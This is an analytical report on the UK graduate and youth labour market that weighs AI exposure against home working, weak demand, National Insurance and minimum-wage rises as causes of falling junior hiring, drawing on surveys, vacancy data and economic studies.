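If the number of applications had stayed the same since 2022/23, the number of jobs would have had to fall by 39% to raise the ratio of applications per job from 86 to 141. ISE members have reported far smaller cuts. The ratio's largest rise, 59% in one year, came in 2024, before they began to cut graduate hiring.

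Suppose 1,000 graduates compete for 100 jobs and each applies for ten. Employers get 100 applications per job. If AI helps every graduate apply for 16, employers get 160 per job and each application is less likely to succeed, but one graduate in ten still gets a job.

There is good evidence that AI has made applying easier. ISE's *How to ride the tidal wave of applications* (2026) describes candidates using AI to apply for dozens of jobs in one session. It also cites figures from AMS, a recruitment company, showing that the average number of applications per graduate job rose from 47 in 2022 to 94 in 2025. In the ISE's 2026 survey, 92% of employers suspected or confirmed misconduct by applicants, most often unauthorised use of AI in interviews and online tests.

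AI can't explain all of the increase, because applications more than doubled between 2002/03 and 2022/23, mostly before students had chatbots. Tyler points to online forms, anxious students who apply more widely, and employers who have lowered their academic requirements, which makes more people eligible.

Some of the extra competition is probably real. Birchall attributes it to a backlog, with three years of graduates now looking for work at once, and HRreview reported that applications had doubled since 2023. The Civil Service Fast Stream, a government training scheme, received 72,691 applications in 2025 and recommended 754 candidates, about one in 96. Researchers would need to count applicants instead of applications to find out how far a typical graduate's chances have fallen.

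The average of 140 applications per job also makes competition look fiercer than the totals do. In 2024, ISE members received about 1.2 million applications for just under 17,000 graduate jobs, or roughly 71 per job. The average is higher probably because the ISE averages each employer's own ratio. If one employer gets 5,000 applications for 100 jobs and another gets 2,300 for ten, their ratios are 50 and 230, which average 140. Together, they received 66 applications per job.

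### Internships and apprenticeships

Employers in the 2026 survey cut internships and work placements, while applications for internships rose by 27%, according to Times Higher Education's *Employers cut student work experience roles as demand rises* (2026). This may be more worrying than the graduate figures, because employers use internships to find future recruits, and fewer interns could lead to a smaller graduate intake a year or two later. Internships are also one of the easiest costs for a company to cut.

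The cut to internships is new. ISE's *5 internship and placement trends to watch in 2026* (2025) reported that members hired 2% more interns in 2024/25 and 4% fewer students on longer placements. Digital and IT employers hired 8% more interns that year, while charities and public sector employers hired 17% fewer and cut placements by 48%. This pattern does not look much like an effect of AI.

In 2025, members hired 8% more school and college leavers, mostly as apprentices, but 8% fewer graduates. Total hiring fell because graduates were the much larger group. For example, if employers had hired 810 graduates and 190 school leavers the year before, the same changes would give 745 and 205, a total fall of 5%.

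Part of this was a deliberate shift. Tyler looked at 55 employers that recruited both graduates and school leavers and found that 33 were moving the balance towards school leavers. On average, those 33 cut graduate hiring by 21% and raised school-leaver hiring by 12%. Only about ten of them both cut graduate hiring and raised school-leaver hiring. Most of the others cut both at different rates or cut only graduate hiring.

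Isherwood linked the shift to government policy, China Daily reported. Large companies pay an apprenticeship levy, a payroll charge that they can spend on training, and the government was about to stop them from using it for higher-level courses for existing staff. Hiring school leavers was another way to use the money. AI could still have encouraged some employers to rethink their graduate schemes, but if it were removing simple office work, a rise in the number of the least experienced recruits would be surprising.

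School-leaver jobs help only the graduates who can get them, and those graduates may displace 18-year-olds. In 2025, 40% of ISE employers said more graduates were applying for these roles. A 2026 article in The Boar, a student newspaper, reported a "62% increase" in such applications (Brooks, *Graduates apply for school-leavers jobs as hiring dries up*). The ISE's 40% was a share of employers, so the 62% may also be the share of employers who noticed a rise, rather than the size of the rise. Birchall has seen something similar in hospitality, where employers were giving graduates permanent jobs that students used to do.

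### What recruiters say about AI

ISE members did not blame AI for the cuts in 2025. Tyler wrote that October that "no one is telling us that AI is replacing entry level jobs (yet)", and Isherwood had said much the same in July. The steepest falls in graduate hiring that year were in pharmaceuticals and IT. AI could explain the fall in IT, but it is a less obvious explanation for the fall in pharmaceuticals.

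The wording had softened a little by spring 2026. In April, ISE (2026) described employers as "yet to replace most entry-level jobs", which leaves open whether they had replaced some. The ISE survey summed up as "reshaped not replaced" followed in May, with responses from 144 employers. An earlier ISE outlook, *What’s the outlook for student employment in 2026?*, had stressed financial pressure and rising employment costs.

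These statements are hard to reconcile with the Work Foundation's poll, in which 43% of business leaders said AI or automation had reduced entry-level roles. One reason may be that different people answered. Recruiters who run graduate schemes may not know why a department asked for fewer trainees, and a manager who needs one fewer trainee because the team works faster with AI might not think of this as AI replacing a job.

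The ISE also has an interest in a healthy market for student recruitment, just as Adzuna benefits from front-page headlines. Neither interest is a reason to doubt the numbers, but both might affect how the organisations describe them. Recruiters' silence about AI is moderate evidence that it wasn't the main reason for the 8% fall in 2025, and much weaker evidence that it played no part.

### What happened to the graduates

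The best check on both measures is to ask graduates what they are doing, as the official Graduate Outcomes survey does 15 months after they finish their courses. *What do graduates do? 2026/27* (Greaves, 2026) reports the survey's latest results, which cover people who graduated in 2023/24 and include answers from 181,965 British first-degree graduates.

| First-degree graduates after 15 months | Previous year | Latest |
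|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | 6.2% | 6.8% |
| In professional-level work, as a share of those in work | 71.9% | 70.9% |

The rise in unemployment equals about 1,100 more people among those who answered. Of all who answered, 54.8% worked full-time, 13.1% worked part-time and 11% combined work with study. Charlie Ball, head of labour market intelligence at the education technology body Jisc, writes in *A cooling not a collapse* that unemployment among recent graduates stayed above 8% for several years during the last recession.

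These graduates were looking for work from about the summer of 2024 until late 2025, when job sites were already reporting that graduate adverts had dropped by a third. The share in professional work fell by only one percentage point, which would be unlikely if a third of all professional openings for new graduates had gone. The survey ended before the 45% fall in 2026, so it can't yet show whether professional openings fell that much.

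Ball examined the changes by occupation in *The graduate jobs market isn’t collapsing* (2026). Fewer graduates became programmers and management consultants, as expected if AI were the cause. But numbers also fell in teaching, housing and human resources, and accounting and law had some of the biggest increases. Education and government had by far the largest falls of any industry. Ball thinks public sector cuts did more damage than AI, especially outside the big cities.

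The gains in accountancy and law are evidence against the view that AI was already removing junior office work on a large scale in 2025. They are weaker evidence against predictions about 2026, since many of those trainees accepted their offers when AI was less capable. *The graduate labour market in Spring 2026* (Ball, 2026) includes widespread job substitution by AI among the possible shocks to the medium-term outlook.

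### Does any of this corroborate Morgan Stanley?

Morgan Stanley's first survey found a net loss of 8% of British jobs, and the ISE found an 8% fall in graduate hiring over much of the same period. The match is a coincidence, since the first figure is a share of all jobs and the second is a share of one year's graduate recruits. If a company with 1,000 staff usually hires 50 graduates a year, an 8% cut in graduate hiring would mean four fewer recruits, while a net loss of 8% of its jobs would mean 80 fewer staff. Even closing the graduate scheme would account for only 50 of those 80.

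The employers also differ, since many beginners in the industries covered by the bank's first survey would be checkout or warehouse staff. The ISE's closest group, which combines retail, tourism and makers of everyday consumer goods, hired 27% more placement students in 2024/25. This does not suggest that employers are giving up on young recruits, although placements are a small part of their hiring.

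The bank's second survey is a better match because it covered banking, technology and professional services. It described graduate hiring as "relatively resilient", which agrees with the stable year reported by the ISE but is hard to reconcile with Adzuna's count. None of the graduate data can test the finding that British employers were most likely to cut jobs requiring two to five years' experience, because even graduates surveyed after 15 months haven't reached that stage.

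Large employers were taking on fewer graduates by 2025, and openly advertised graduate jobs were still falling fast in 2026. But these figures don't support a loss anywhere near as large as the bank's. They also provide little sign that AI was the main cause of the decline, though they don't rule out a smaller effect.

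## Do firms and occupations more exposed to AI hire fewer juniors?

Firms and occupations more exposed to AI mostly do hire fewer juniors, but home working explains the pattern at least as well as AI does. Since 2022, British employers have cut job adverts fastest for the jobs whose tasks AI could speed up most, and a study found that British firms with many such jobs had cut junior posts. But most of these jobs also moved to home working in 2020, and most of the link with AI disappears once researchers account for that.

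In these studies, researchers score jobs by how much AI could help with them, then compare what happened to jobs with high and low scores. The results don't depend on what executives believe caused a change.

### How an exposure score is built

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, started from surveys in which British workers rated the importance of up to 44 tasks, such as writing short documents or carrying heavy objects. For each task in each of 25 groups of occupations, they asked an AI model how likely it was that a language model could cut the time needed by at least a quarter. Savings that would require extra software counted for half. A job's score is the average of these ratings, weighted by importance:

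exposure = sum of (rating × importance) ÷ sum of importance

Suppose an office junior says that writing letters is essential (an importance of 1), checking figures is very important (0.75) and dealing with visitors is fairly important (0.5). If the AI ratings are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the job scores 1.3 ÷ 2.25, or 0.58.

A job's exposure score depends heavily on which AI model assigns it, so the number itself means little. *Nine Raters, One Index*, a 2026 revision by Henseke and colleagues, repeated the scoring with nine models, and the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. The models ranked the jobs much more consistently, so comparing more exposed jobs with less exposed ones is more reliable than claiming that some percentage of jobs is "highly exposed".

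Among workers in the same broad class of occupation, someone three-quarters of the way up the ranking was about 23 percentage points more likely to report using AI software than someone a quarter of the way up. About a third of that difference disappeared when the researchers allowed for other workplace technology, so the score partly measures how much of a job is done on a computer.

People in their twenties ranked about seven or eight places out of 100 lower for AI exposure than those in their thirties, forties and fifties. If exposure alone decided who lost out, mid-career staff would suffer more than juniors, so any extra harm to juniors must come from how firms use AI or cut staff.

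### Comparing two changes

Bloomberg's analysis of official figures on online vacancies, which Insurance Journal carried, is the simplest British comparison. It puts jobs likely to be affected by AI, such as software developers and consultants, in one group and all other jobs in another. Setting each group's 2022 level at 100 gives this:

| | 2022 | January 2026 report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
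| Jobs likely to be affected by AI | 100 | 63 | −37 |
| Other jobs | 100 | 74 | −26 |
| Difference | | | −11 |

Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. They use the fall of 26 to estimate the effect of everything that hit both groups, such as a slowing economy. AI might explain the remaining 11 points. If the exposed group had followed the others, it would have had 74 adverts. It had 11 fewer, a shortfall of 15%.

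The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without AI. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups followed the same trend beforehand.

The assumption is doubtful because the comparison starts in 2022, and hiring boomed in 2021 and 2022. If exposed jobs had stood at 63 on this scale in 2019 and the others at 74, both would now be back at their pre-boom levels, and the 11-point gap would show only that exposed jobs had boomed more.

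The comparison can also misstate the total effect. If a company advertises for an electrician instead of a programmer, one group loses an advert and the other gains one, so the gap widens by two even though the total hasn't changed. If AI reduced hiring equally in both groups, the gap would not widen.

Bloomberg also reported that vacancies across the economy had fallen by about half a million since 2022, and that professional services, administrative services, IT and similar sectors accounted for a fifth of the decline. Even if AI had caused all of that fifth, most of the decline would need another explanation.

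### What British job adverts show

The consultancy McKinsey put the fall at 38% for exposed occupations, nearly double the fall elsewhere, according to NDTV's *AI Drives 38% Decline In White-Collar Jobs In UK, Finds McKinsey*. The January 2026 post on Bank Underground found that new adverts had dropped by almost 40% since mid-2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, more than twice the drop in the least exposed fifth. Edward Egan, who wrote the post, warned that exposed occupations might simply be more sensitive to an economic slowdown.

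In August, a second Bank of England staff member reported figures that look much smaller. *Canaries in the column?* (Schlicht, 2026) combined several published exposure scores and found that job adverts fell by 15% in the most exposed third of occupations, 10% in the middle third and 6% in the least exposed third. Adverts fell most sharply in customer service (23%) and administration (22%).

The two posts probably agree. The notes to Schlicht's chart refer to year-on-year changes between 2023 and early 2026, so the 15% looks like an average annual fall. Three years of 15% falls would reduce adverts by 39%, and three years of 6% falls would reduce them by 17%, very close to what Egan found.

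Schlicht found a strong link between AI exposure and falling job adverts across 26 groups of occupations, but none across industries. Schlicht's explanation is that industries mix different kinds of work. Professional services, for example, includes both accountants and building services staff. Mixing would certainly weaken the link, but highly exposed occupations make up 84% of employment in finance, so some link should still be visible. Its absence suggests that industries with little exposure to AI were also cutting vacancies heavily, for reasons unrelated to AI. Schlicht says it is "premature" to attribute the fall in adverts to AI with confidence.

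Henseke and colleagues estimated in 2025 that job adverts in the second quarter of that year were 5.5% lower than they would have been if the earlier relationship between exposure and hiring had continued. Their revision extends the data on new adverts to June 2026 and uses a stricter comparison, between occupations within the same broad group, to avoid simply comparing office jobs with manual ones. Adverts still fell more in the more exposed occupations, but those occupations were already on a different trend before ChatGPT, and the researchers no longer think they can identify an effect of AI from their data.

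These analyses show where employers are hiring less, but none of them separates junior jobs from senior ones.

### The British study of junior posts

Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, scored occupations and firms by their exposure to AI. According to PoliticsHome, the study used job adverts and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that AI could do in about half the time, and a firm's score is the average across its employees, as Teeselink explained in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026). A company of 50 programmers and 50 cleaners would score halfway between the two occupations.

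After ChatGPT's release, highly exposed firms reduced employment by 4.5% relative to less exposed firms and became 16 percentage points less likely to post a new vacancy. Junior roles accounted for almost all of the reduction in employment. PoliticsHome reported a 5.8% fall in junior posts. If the 4.5% and 5.8% come from the same calculation, juniors must have held about three-quarters of the jobs, so "junior" here covers far more people than new graduates.

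The losses were larger at higher-paying firms, for which eWeek's *Study Warns AI May Wipe Out 3M Low-Skilled UK Jobs by 2035* cites a fall of about 9.4%. In low-wage industries, exposed and less exposed firms behaved much the same.

Teeselink's study is weak support for Morgan Stanley's first survey, even though both found British job losses linked to AI. The bank interviewed supermarkets, transport companies and other employers with many low-paid staff, but Teeselink found little difference at such employers. The 4.5% loss in Teeselink's study also built up over more than two years, while the bank's respondents reported a net loss of 8% in one year.

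Teeselink told Singh that exposed and less exposed firms had similar trends before ChatGPT. This is only partly reassuring, because the study starts in 2021 and so has less than two years of data from before ChatGPT, all from an unusual period when companies were rehiring after the pandemic. Both groups of firms could have followed similar trends during that boom and still declined at different speeds when it ended. Henseke and colleagues, whose job advert data start in 2017, did find different trends before ChatGPT.

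Teeselink also doesn't claim that AI is doing the work of the juniors who weren't hired. Firms may have hired fewer juniors because they didn't know whether they would need them in a few years, in which case "this could all just reflect uncertainty". A law firm might put off recruiting ten trainees until it knows what AI will be able to do by the time they qualify. AI would still be the reason those trainees weren't hired, but the firm could decide to recruit later.

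### Home working

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) makes the strongest case against blaming AI. It uses data on 243 million new hires from online CVs and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Britain accounts for 39 million of the hires.

In these CV data, monthly junior hires in Britain, meaning those at the two lowest levels of seniority, fell by 22% between 2017–19 and 2023–25, while hires at higher levels rose by 15%. Juniors' share of all hires fell from 64% to 54%. Most of the CVs come from LinkedIn, which covers office workers better than shop or warehouse staff.

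Lambert and Schindler gave each occupation two scores, one for AI exposure and one for home working. The home-working score is the share of the occupation's job adverts in 2021 and 2022 that offered remote or hybrid work. The two rankings are very similar, with a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both, and electricians and cleaners are near the bottom.

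The next table shows how many percentage points the junior share of hires fell for each standard deviation increase in exposure. The researchers tested each score alone and then both in the same calculation. They did this once by comparing occupations within regions and once by comparing groups of occupations within firms.

| | Tested alone | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Home working, by region | −1.69 | −1.42 |
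| AI exposure, by region | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Home working, by firm | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| AI exposure, by firm | −1.59 | −0.45 |

When analysed separately, the scores for AI exposure and home working could each plausibly explain weaker junior hiring. When both are included in the same analysis, home working keeps more than four-fifths of its effect, while AI exposure loses about 70%. In many of the researchers' tests, the remaining AI effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The 2021–22 boom can't be the whole explanation for these results, because the researchers measured the changes from before the pandemic.

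The home-working effect is fairly large. Lambert and Schindler compare financial analysts, who can often work from home, with construction carpenters, who can't. They estimate that by 2025 home working had shifted about one in 20 new analyst hires from a junior to a more senior person. They attribute this to beginners being harder to supervise and learning more slowly when colleagues are at home, and cite Emanuel and colleagues, who found that software engineers got 18% more feedback when they sat near their co-workers.

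Firms that advertised remote work in 2021 and 2022 later reduced the share of juniors among their hires, and the share of their adverts asking for no more than three years' experience, by about one percentage point more than firms whose jobs had similar scores for suitability to remote work. This is better evidence than a score, but firms choose whether to offer remote work. A software company that was desperate for staff in 2021 might have offered it to attract applicants, then stopped hiring juniors when its growth slowed.

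Lambert and Schindler found one contrary result in Britain. They ran 16 tests, covering hires and adverts in four countries at two levels of detail. AI exposure and home working both predicted a fall in the junior share only for British hires compared by region. AI may have mattered more in Britain, but even if it had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one of the 16 crossing the usual 5% significance threshold would be better than even. The result did not appear in the comparison within British firms.

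In a separate British analysis, Henseke and colleagues found that the link between AI exposure and falling job adverts disappeared when they allowed for the share of each occupation's full-time staff who mainly worked from home in the year to June 2022. They concluded that their data could not clearly separate AI exposure from home working.

### Is the test fair to AI?

The home-working score records what employers offered, while the AI score is a forecast of what the technology could do. If AI is the true cause but its score poorly reflects where firms use it, the effect could be wrongly attributed to home working because home working is better measured.

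Lambert and Schindler tested this with simulated data in which AI caused the entire fall. Even when they added as much random error to the AI score as it contained real information, the analysis wrongly attributed the fall to home working in fewer than 5% of runs. The test does not cover consistent errors in the score, such as underrating tasks that AI systems only learned to do in 2025.

Home working may also have made junior office jobs easier to automate. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic broke these jobs into routine digital tasks. A junior who used to get tasks in person now gets them as written instructions, which a manager can also give to a chatbot. If that is right, controlling for home working removes part of AI's real effect, because AI would do the most damage in the jobs that had gone remote. Schlicht raises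 a similar possibility, that remote work started the move away from juniors and AI gives firms a reason to continue.

The next few years should help to separate the effect of AI from that of home working. Lambert and Schindler's figures show that the share of adverts mentioning remote work has been broadly stable since 2022, while AI use has climbed steeply. If home working is the main cause, the gap in junior hiring between exposed and other jobs should level off as firms get better at training people remotely, but if AI is responsible, the gap should keep growing.

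### Did the fall start too early?

The timing of the decline makes it harder to attribute to AI, as Morgan Frank's work on exposed job markets already suggested. Lambert and Schindler date the break in junior hiring to late 2022, and Forked Lightning dates its start in the same chart to early 2022. American firms' use of AI was still close to zero in early 2023, so even by the later date companies had had hardly any time to reorganise around it.

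US adverts for junior and senior posts in highly exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, according to research by Iscenko and Millet summarised in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). Central banks were then raising interest rates, which makes it more expensive for firms to borrow to expand. Technology companies and their consultants depend heavily on other firms' plans to expand, so their hiring would probably have fallen more than average even without AI.

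AI could still have prolonged the decline, particularly from 2025, when its use accelerated. But a simple comparison of 2022 with today will overstate AI's effect, because the decline had already begun.

One group of American results is harder to explain this way. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger counted firms as adopting AI if they advertised for staff to integrate it into the business. Junior employment then fell at those firms relative to senior employment, mainly because they hired fewer people. Lambert and Schindler's objection to exposure scores applies less to this method, because it relies on a sign of actual adoption. Firms hiring AI specialists may still differ from others in relevant ways, including how much of their work is remote.

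### When the score changes, so does the answer

In Morgan Stanley's April 2026 analysis of the American labour market, the link between AI exposure and unemployment among young workers weakened when the bank used its own measures of automation. Diego Anzoategui, one of the bank's economists, said there "may still be some noise in the results". Across all workers, AI's effect looked limited once the economists accounted for some occupations always suffering more in a downturn, and they thought accounting for other shocks might shrink it further.

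Morgan Stanley had no obvious reason to play down the American evidence in April, since its January survey had reported such large job losses in Britain. But the analysis measures unemployment, so it would miss some of the damage, such as when a graduate takes a bar job because no accountancy firm is recruiting.

Scores also differ in what they are meant to predict. King's College London describes a newer index by Teeselink and Philip Moreira Tomei that ranks jobs by how easily AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The workers it ranks as most exposed are quite different from the writers, analysts and programmers at the top of earlier lists. If much of AI's recent progress comes from this kind of training, studies using older scores may include some affected jobs in the comparison group, which would make AI's effect look too small.

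Two jobs with the same score can also have different prospects. Teeselink and Daniel Carey studied hundreds of millions of adverts in 39 countries, and King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports that adverts fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations with many exposed tasks. The effect depended on which tasks AI could do. Pay tends to fall when AI takes over the hard parts of a job, because more people can do the rest, and to rise when it takes over the easy parts, because the job then demands more expertise. Losing the easy parts is good for an experienced conveyancer but probably not for a school leaver who would have started on them.

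### America, Denmark and Finland

In the best-known American estimate, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16% relative decline in employment among young workers in exposed occupations. The estimate was 13% in an earlier version of their study. The decline is relative to the employment of less exposed young workers, so it would be 16% if employment fell by 6% among the exposed group and rose by 12% among the less exposed one.

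The study controls for shocks to whole firms, but a firm under pressure might freeze its software projects and keep its accounts department. That would appear in the results as a difference linked to AI exposure. The study also doesn't control for home working as Lambert and Schindler do.

Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026), in *Across the Atlantic*, applied a similar method to large firms in the United States and the European Union. Early-career employment fell more in exposed groups in both places, and by similar amounts once the researchers removed the effects of shocks to whole firms. This makes a purely American cause unlikely, but home working also spread in both places and remains a possible explanation. Like Teeselink's, their data begin in 2021.

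The investment bank Goldman Sachs found much smaller effects. According to City AM's *Goldman*, each 10% of occupational exposure was associated with 0.1 percentage points less annual headcount growth in the United States, France and Canada. The reduction for entry-level workers was more than 0.2 points in the United States and more than 0.6 in Australia. At the American rate, an occupation with 50% exposure would lose about one percentage point of entry-level growth a year. That could add up over a decade, but few people looking for work this year would notice it.

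A Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, cited by Lambert and Schindler, linked surveys of actual AI use to official employment records. It found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Bagnoli and colleagues cite a study of Finland's whole population that compared occupations more and less exposed to AI over the same two years. It found only small differences in pay and employment, none distinguishable from chance.

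Lambert and Schindler suggest that the American and Danish results differ because exposure scores reflect home working and surveys of AI use don't. That would explain the Danish result but not the result for Finland, where the researchers also used exposure scores and still found almost no effect. Differences in the business cycle or in employment protection may have mattered as well.

The Nordic results are the more convincing evidence about AI's first two years because they rest on official records and, in Denmark, on data on actual AI use. But they are a poor guide to 2026, because in late 2024 people at work mostly used AI as a chatbot to answer questions, and it could not yet do a day's work on its own. Earnings and hours also show more about what happened to people with jobs than to people who never got one.

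## How much of the fall comes from staff costs and weak demand?

Weak demand may account for about half of the recent rise in the share of young Britons who are neither working nor studying. Published estimates of the effects of payroll tax and youth minimum wages are much smaller. No study has divided the fall in first jobs between these causes and AI, and the existing estimates do not rule out AI having played some part.

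### Fewer vacancies, but lower unemployment

British employers had 690,000 vacancies in August to October 2026, the fewest since 2014 outside the pandemic, according to EconoTimes' *UK Job Vacancies Fall to 690,000 as Small Firms Pull Back* (2026). Yet unemployment fell from 5.1% in the three months to November 2025 to 4.6% in the three months to September 2026.

Both can happen if employers hire less and staff stay put. Business Quarter's *ONS data reveals declining UK job mobility* (2026) puts the monthly hiring rate at 3.3% of jobs in February 2026, down 0.8 percentage points since 2018. The rate at which jobs ended had fallen by 0.6 points, to 3.5%. Hiring had dropped by about a fifth, which harms people looking for a first job much more than people with secure jobs.

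| | 2022 | End of 2025 | Latest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, ages 18–24 | 7.6% (August) | 14% | 14.7% (May release) |
| Not in education, employment or training, ages 16–24 | 10.8% | 12.8% | 12.7% (July to September) |
| On a payroll, ages 16–24 | 54.9% | 50.6% | – |

The first and last unemployment rates come from Trading Economics and Work Foundation's *Youth unemployment rises to highest level in more than a decade* (2026). Neither source gives the ages covered, but both rates fit the series for 18 to 24-year-olds. The 13.7% that newspapers reported for the three months to November 2025 also fits, since The Week's *Why is youth unemployment so high?* gives 14% for that age group a month later.

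The unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 was 16.1% at the end of 2025, or 739,000 people. Full Fact's *Youth unemployment is not at its ‘highest ever’ levels* points out that the rate was higher between 2009 and 2015. The 2025 figure includes sixth-formers looking for weekend work. The rate leaves out people who are neither working nor looking for work, so the 739,000 were only about one in ten of all people that age.

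Many young people not in education, employment or training (NEETs) aren't looking for work. There were 1.012 million NEETs in January to March 2026 (Laleye, *Youth joblessness hits record post-pandemic high*, 2026). By July to September there were 959,000, which was 22,000 fewer than in the previous quarter but 17,000 more than a year earlier (EconoTimes, *UK Youth NEET Count Falls to 959,000 as Inactivity Nears Record*, 2026).

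The quarterly fall may not be real. At the end of 2022 the official survey reached about 4,500 people aged 16 to 24, of whom about 450 were not in employment, education or training (NEET). With a random sample of that size, the estimated number of NEET young people has a margin of error of about 65,000 either way. Doubling the sample would still leave a margin of more than 45,000.

Payroll records confirm the longer decline. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an economics research institute, analysed them in *Why has the NEET rate risen?* (2026). The share of 16 to 24-year-olds on a payroll fell by the equivalent of 330,000 workers between December 2022 and December 2025.

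### How each cause reaches young workers

When sales are flat and loans are expensive, a café chain may put off opening its next branch. Nobody at the existing branches loses a job, but the 15 people it would have hired for the new one have to look for work elsewhere. Youth employment fell much further than adult employment after the recession of the early 1990s, the financial crisis and the pandemic. This time, IFS points to American tariffs and the wars in Ukraine and Iran as causes of high inflation, tighter monetary policy and less confident businesses.

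Employers' National Insurance works differently, because it raises the cost of staff a firm already has as well as new ones. In April 2025 the rate rose from 13.8% to 15%, and employers began paying it on earnings above £5,000 a year instead of £9,100. For anyone earning more than £9,100, the two changes add:

extra tax = £615 + 1.2% of pay above £9,100

The £615 comes from the lowered threshold and is the same for a part-time shop assistant as for a director, so the tax rise is a larger share of pay in low-paid jobs. Employers pay none of this tax for almost all staff under 21.

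The minimum wage matters more for those younger workers. In *Take a chance on me*, a briefing from the Resolution Foundation think tank, Cominetti, Diniz and colleagues (2026) calculate that the rate for ages 18 to 20 rose from 72% of the adult rate in April 2023 to 85% in April 2026, while the rate for ages 16 and 17 rose from 51% to 63%. Workers aged 21 and 22 moved to the full adult rate in 2024.

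### The added cost of one entry-level worker

The adult minimum wage is £12.71 an hour in 2026–27. This table compares what four workers cost with what they would have cost if the old National Insurance rules still applied and the youth rate were still 72% of the adult rate.

| Worker | Annual pay | Added cost per year | Added cost as share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 24, minimum wage, 35 hours a week | £23,132 | £783 (tax) | 3.4% |
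| Aged 24, minimum wage, 15 hours a week | £9,914 | £625 (tax) | 6.3% |
| Aged 19, youth rate, 35 hours a week | About £19,700 | About £3,000 (minimum wage) | 15% |
| Manager | £60,000 | £1,226 (tax) | 2.0% |

The cost of employing the 19-year-old has risen most, but only if the employer pays the lowest legal rate. Many firms already paid young staff at or near the adult rate, so a higher youth rate adds less to their costs. The table leaves out increases in the adult minimum wage, which rose by 7% after inflation in 2024 and 3% in 2025.

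The news site Spill cites an estimate from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research that tax, minimum wage and employment law changes together raised the real cost of hiring entry-level workers by about 7%. This figure is plausible as an average for workers like the first three.

### Do the dates and ages fit?

Employment among people aged 21 to 24 began falling at the end of 2022, two years before the government announced the tax rise. The IFS found no obvious change in the trend at the announcement in October 2024, or when the tax went up the following April. The tax rise can't have started the decline, although it could have kept it going. The largest increases in youth minimum wages also came later, in 2024 and 2025.

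The ages don't fit neatly either.

| Age | Change in share on a payroll, 2022 to 2025 | Minimum wage rise after inflation, 2024 and 2025 | Did the tax rise apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 | −7.3 points | 18%, then 13% | Almost never |
| 18–21 | −1.1 points | 12%, then 12% (ages 18–20) | Only at 21 |
| 22–24 | −4.8 points | 7%, then 3% (ages 23 and over) | Yes |

Employment hardly changed among 18 to 20-year-olds, though it should have fallen sharply if minimum wages were the main cause. Sixteen and 17-year-olds had the largest wage rises and the largest fall in employment. Most of them are in full-time education, so many of the lost jobs were probably weekend or casual work. The fall among 22 to 24-year-olds fits the tax better than the minimum wage, apart from its timing. It would also be consistent with fewer jobs for new graduates, whatever the reason.

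IFS ran a more careful test of the minimum wage by comparing people of the same age in different regions. A £9 minimum affects more employers where a typical 19-year-old earns £10 than where one earns £13. Yet employment did not fall more in places where the minimum was higher relative to typical pay. But the estimates are very imprecise, and three of them have margins of error wide enough to include the entire fall in youth employment over the period.

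### The nearest thing to an estimate of shares

Before 2023, the NEET rate was 1.5 points higher for each additional percentage point of unemployment among people aged 25 to 64. The rate is now about one point higher than that relationship would predict. It rose by two points between 2022 and the end of 2025, so weak demand would explain roughly half of the rise. The Resolution Foundation's *Lost in transition* (2026) took a similar approach for 18 to 24-year-olds and concluded that a weaker jobs market explained just over half of the rise since 2019.

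The half attributed to weak demand is less certain than it looks. When the IFS used adult employment from payroll records instead of survey data on unemployment, the NEET rate was more than two points higher than expected, which would leave nothing for weak demand to explain. In an ordinary downturn, youth employment should also fall most in the regions where adult employment falls most, but it did not. A "weaker jobs market" can also have causes besides weak sales. If AI or payroll tax reduced hiring at all ages, this method would count the damage to young people as part of the downturn.

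The Resolution Foundation attributes the rest of the rise to ill health. Some of that could still reflect a shortage of jobs, because incapacity benefits pay more than unemployment benefits and don't require people to look for work. A young person with anxiety who might have taken a shop job in 2022 may be claiming incapacity benefits in 2026 because they can't find one.

Cominetti and colleagues estimated that 15,000 more 16 to 20-year-olds would have had jobs in 2025–26 if youth minimum wages had stayed at their 2023 share of the adult rate, and 7,000 more under-25s if the old tax threshold had still applied to them. By these estimates, the two changes to staff costs account for 22,000 jobs, about 7% of the 330,000 fall in young people on payrolls.

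The comparison understates the tax's role, because the tax existed for only part of those three years. An earlier analysis by the Resolution Foundation found that the number of 18 to 24-year-olds in payrolled jobs fell by 36,000 in the 14 months to September 2025. A loss of 7,000 would be about a fifth of that. The estimate also covers only the threshold, leaving out the increases in the tax rate and the adult minimum wage.

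Estimates like these assume that employers respond to higher costs much as they did in the past. Cominetti and colleagues warn that further minimum wage rises could do more harm in a weak labour market. But even if the effect of both policies were three times the estimate, it would account for only a fifth of the three-year fall.

### Shops, software and small firms

*Labour Market Briefing* (Vigar, Learning and Work Institute, 2026) reports that retail and hospitality lost 140,000 jobs in a year. The number of employees across the whole economy fell by less, 111,000 in the year to August, according to the ONS's *Labour market overview, UK* (2026). The two figures come from different counts, but they suggest that employment in the rest of the economy did not fall overall.

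Staff costs would explain these losses well, because shops and cafés employ many low-paid part-timers and AI can't stack shelves or carry plates. But both industries would also have fewer jobs if customers had less money to spend.

Online job adverts are stronger evidence for the staff-cost explanation. Jack Kennedy, an economist at the job site Indeed, found that over three years British adverts for jobs near the minimum wage fell more sharply than those for better-paid work. The opposite happened in Germany and France, according to a Reuters story in the Taipei Times (2026). German and French employers can buy the same AI, so something particular to Britain probably hurt low-paid hiring. Kennedy blamed increases in National Insurance and the minimum wage, though the three-year period began before the largest of them.

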